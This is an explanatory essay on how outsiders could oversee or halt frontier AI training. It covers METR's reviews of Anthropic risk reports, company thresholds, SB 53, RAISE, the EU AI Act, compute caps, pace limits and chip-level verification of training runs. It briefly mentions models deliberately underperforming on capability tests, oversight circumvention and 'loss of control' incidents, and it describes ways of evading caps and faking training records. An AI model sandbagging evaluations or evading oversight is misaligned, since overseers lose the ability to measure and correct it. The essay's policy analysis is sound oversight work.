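METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence so far of what an outsider can achieve just by reading and publishing. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR found that the evidence in another February report, on the risks of automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

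The August report shows why access to private material matters. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

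The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public statement may have been literally true. But someone who read only that statement would probably have imagined a smaller effect. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic could have pointed this out.

Redactions can still leave the public relying on the evaluator's word. METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it notes. After Anthropic heavily redacted the November study, however, METR admitted that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal, Infobae reports.

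### A threshold with no brake attached

Company safety policies define levels of AI ability that call for stronger precautions. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed among their common features a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appeared before the company had suitable safeguards.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. After METR's November study, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, thezvi reports. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

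Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop training. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. By the end of November the company had nevertheless postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged whether the threshold had been met and chose the response, and it can decide when to resume.

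OpenAI's "Critical" level had more direct consequences. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached it, the company kept many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs paused until they met stricter security requirements. A company threshold can therefore slow training, at least when the remedy is mostly engineering work that the company expects to finish within weeks.

### What the law requires

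Laws for the largest developers mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, which could matter if outside evaluators can't talk to staff freely.

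New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), equal to 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the main requirements cover. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on access. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

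The EU AI Act gives outsiders the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Developers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

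Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't stop its developer from training another. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise from circumventing oversight. A company could therefore use a very capable model for its own research for some time before the strictest rules applied to it.

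The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies choose their own auditors.

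None of these arrangements gives an outsider the power to stop a training run, though a court might be able to. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies to try to block further development of the most advanced models. But lawsuits are usually slow, and a judge would have to find that existing law justified ordering a halt. The US government has already used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models, which shows that it can act quickly against models in use.

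Congress could create a specific power to stop AI development. Calvin lists a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. As he reads it, the bill would let the executive branch block the development or deployment of an AI system, but only after meeting an extremely high standard. It would also, in his reading, override significant parts of state law. The federal power would be new even if it were hard to use, but it might be a bad trade if the bill removed state powers that are easier to use.

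### Caps on computation

The simplest way to give outsiders authority over training is to require their permission for any run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Large runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Developers also know roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts, whereas they learn what the model can do only during or after the run.

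In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used for GPT-4, and require monitoring of those above 10²².

The main weakness of a fixed cap is that algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a run of the same size has 27 times the effective compute after three years. To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. The table starts with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes chips like Nvidia's H100 that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice.

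| Years | Effective compute under a fixed cap | Cap that keeps effective compute constant | Chips needed to reach the falling cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 6 | 729 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 44 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 2 |

The falling cap soon becomes very hard to enforce. Inspectors could probably find 32,000 chips in a data centre, but 44 would fit in a small office, and newer chips would reduce the number further.

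A fixed cap would still slow growth considerably. As of early 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing 4.5-fold a year. Combined with threefold yearly growth in efficiency, that increases effective compute 13.5-fold a year, or about 2,500-fold in three years. Under the cap, only efficiency would grow, so effective compute would take three years to grow 27-fold instead of about 15 months.

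A cap might also slow efficiency gains, if researchers need experiments close to the largest scale to make discoveries. If efficiency grew by only 50% a year, effective compute would rise 3.4-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. But the evidence on whether large experiments are a bottleneck is contradictory, so regulators couldn't count on that slowdown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would deal with the problem by also restricting research into more efficient algorithms. Such research is much harder to police, since some of it needs few chips or none.

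A cap also needs rules about what counts as part of a run. Otherwise, a developer could avoid it by dividing training into several stages, each below the limit, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, which deals with the first method. Counting the computation used to train the large model would be harder, especially if another company owned that model.

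### Limits on pace

Regulators could instead limit how much models' ability rises each month. This differs from the flexible cap that OpenAI's leaders have proposed, which would limit the level of ability. The world's leading models had been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or slightly more than one a month. Under a limit of half a point a month, they would gain six a year. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the doubling time would lengthen from about four months to ten.

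Unlike a cap on computation, this limit would cover better algorithms automatically, but compliance would be hard to measure. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon alone is equivalent to about 18 points, or three years of the monthly allowance. A composite index should be less noisy than one horizon, but regulators would still have trouble distinguishing a half-point violation from measurement error. Developers would also benefit from low scores. They could avoid training for the tests in the index, or a model might deliberately underperform. Ability on tasks that are hard to score could also rise without affecting the index.

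Ord suggests that companies report the generation times of their feedback loops. This would help outsiders judge whether they could respond in time, though it wouldn't restrict what companies do. If a company reports every three months and its generation time is one month, three generations pass between reports. A generation time also reveals little about how a company achieves its improvements, so protecting trade secrets would be a weak reason to withhold it. "Generation" would need a careful definition, though, because it isn't obvious where one generation ends when a company updates its models continuously.

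### Checking a run without seeing the model

An international cap would need inspectors who can detect violations without learning how each country's models work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes a system designed for this purpose. The title refers to Chinchilla, an early DeepMind language model.

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the weights. It doesn't reveal them, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that produce the same number.
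2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the program, the data in the order used, and regular snapshots of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints. For each one, the developer has to produce a training record that contains the matching weights.
4. Inspectors check the record by repeating parts of the run. They load one snapshot, train on the recorded data and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot.

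Once inspectors trust the record, they can add up the computation it lists and compare the total with the cap. They could run the checks on computers that both sides trust, so the weights and data never leave the developer's control.

Random sampling makes this affordable. If an illegal run uses a share f of all the chips, the chance that a sample of s chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

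If a training run uses 2% of the chips, inspecting 150 chips at random gives a 95% chance of detecting it, provided each of the run's chips that is inspected has kept a fingerprint from the run. The same calculation applies to false records. If a developer has faked 5% of the intervals between snapshots, repeating the computation for 60 randomly chosen intervals gives a 95% chance of finding a fake. For a record with 1,000 intervals, that would take 6% of the original computation.

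The calculation fails if a country has chips that the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards. This is easier than tracking most goods because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. But chips sold before tracking began could remain outside the system for years.

Researchers have since built some of the parts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests for false training records. One relies on a model's tendency to predict data unusually well just after training on it, which means a snapshot of the model contains some evidence of what it recently learned from. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, and these differences accumulate until an honest repetition of a training run no longer matches the original. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) recorded how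 the original chips had rounded and used this to reproduce the training of a small version of GPT-2 exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Nvidia has also developed optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in.

This is still far short of a working inspection system for the largest runs. Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder because the record also has to include every random choice the model made and everything its tools returned. OpenAI's Control Room already registers each research job that uses a model, which could be a starting point for inspectors. But they would have to trust OpenAI's software, while Shavit's system is meant to work even if the developer tries to cheat.

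Verification also only detects a violation, which someone must then stop. Monthly inspections would give inspectors about three chances to discover a 90-day run before it finished. James Petrie (2024) proposes that chips need a licence that expires unless an authority renews it, so an outsider could stop a run by not renewing the licence. Nvidia strongly opposes remote "kill switches", arguing that they would help hackers. An expiring licence is probably safer than a switch that anyone with the right code can press, but an attacker who blocked renewals could still shut down computing that hospitals or power companies rely on. Whoever issued the licences would also have enormous power over everyone else.

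### Competition, antitrust law and secrecy

Companies say that they can't slow down alone because rivals would overtake them. After OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which observed that neither company was stopping. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can pause briefly without falling far behind. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If rivals' time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 15% while a company stood still for 25 days, and eightfold if it stood still for a year. The risk of being overtaken is therefore a much stronger objection to a long pause without an agreement than to a short one.

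An agreement between companies to slow AI development may be illegal, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

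The legal risk is a good reason for companies to be careful about private agreements, but it doesn't count against limits set by law. If a statute imposed the same cap on every developer, they wouldn't need to agree on one themselves. A company can also pause on its own, as OpenAI did.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because the information outsiders need to judge a risk is often commercially valuable. McCandlish's argument that disclosure could help other developers go faster is plausible, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost any embarrassing finding about the pace of its research.

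Evaluators can see confidential evidence without publishing it, if the companies trust them not to pass it on. Reuters reports that negotiators have considered having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Barring work at two companies seems reasonable, though it would strain a field with so few qualified people. Having employees watch evaluators could easily discourage staff from speaking openly. METR has instead asked for private interviews with staff, and for companies to disclose the limits they place on access and redaction.
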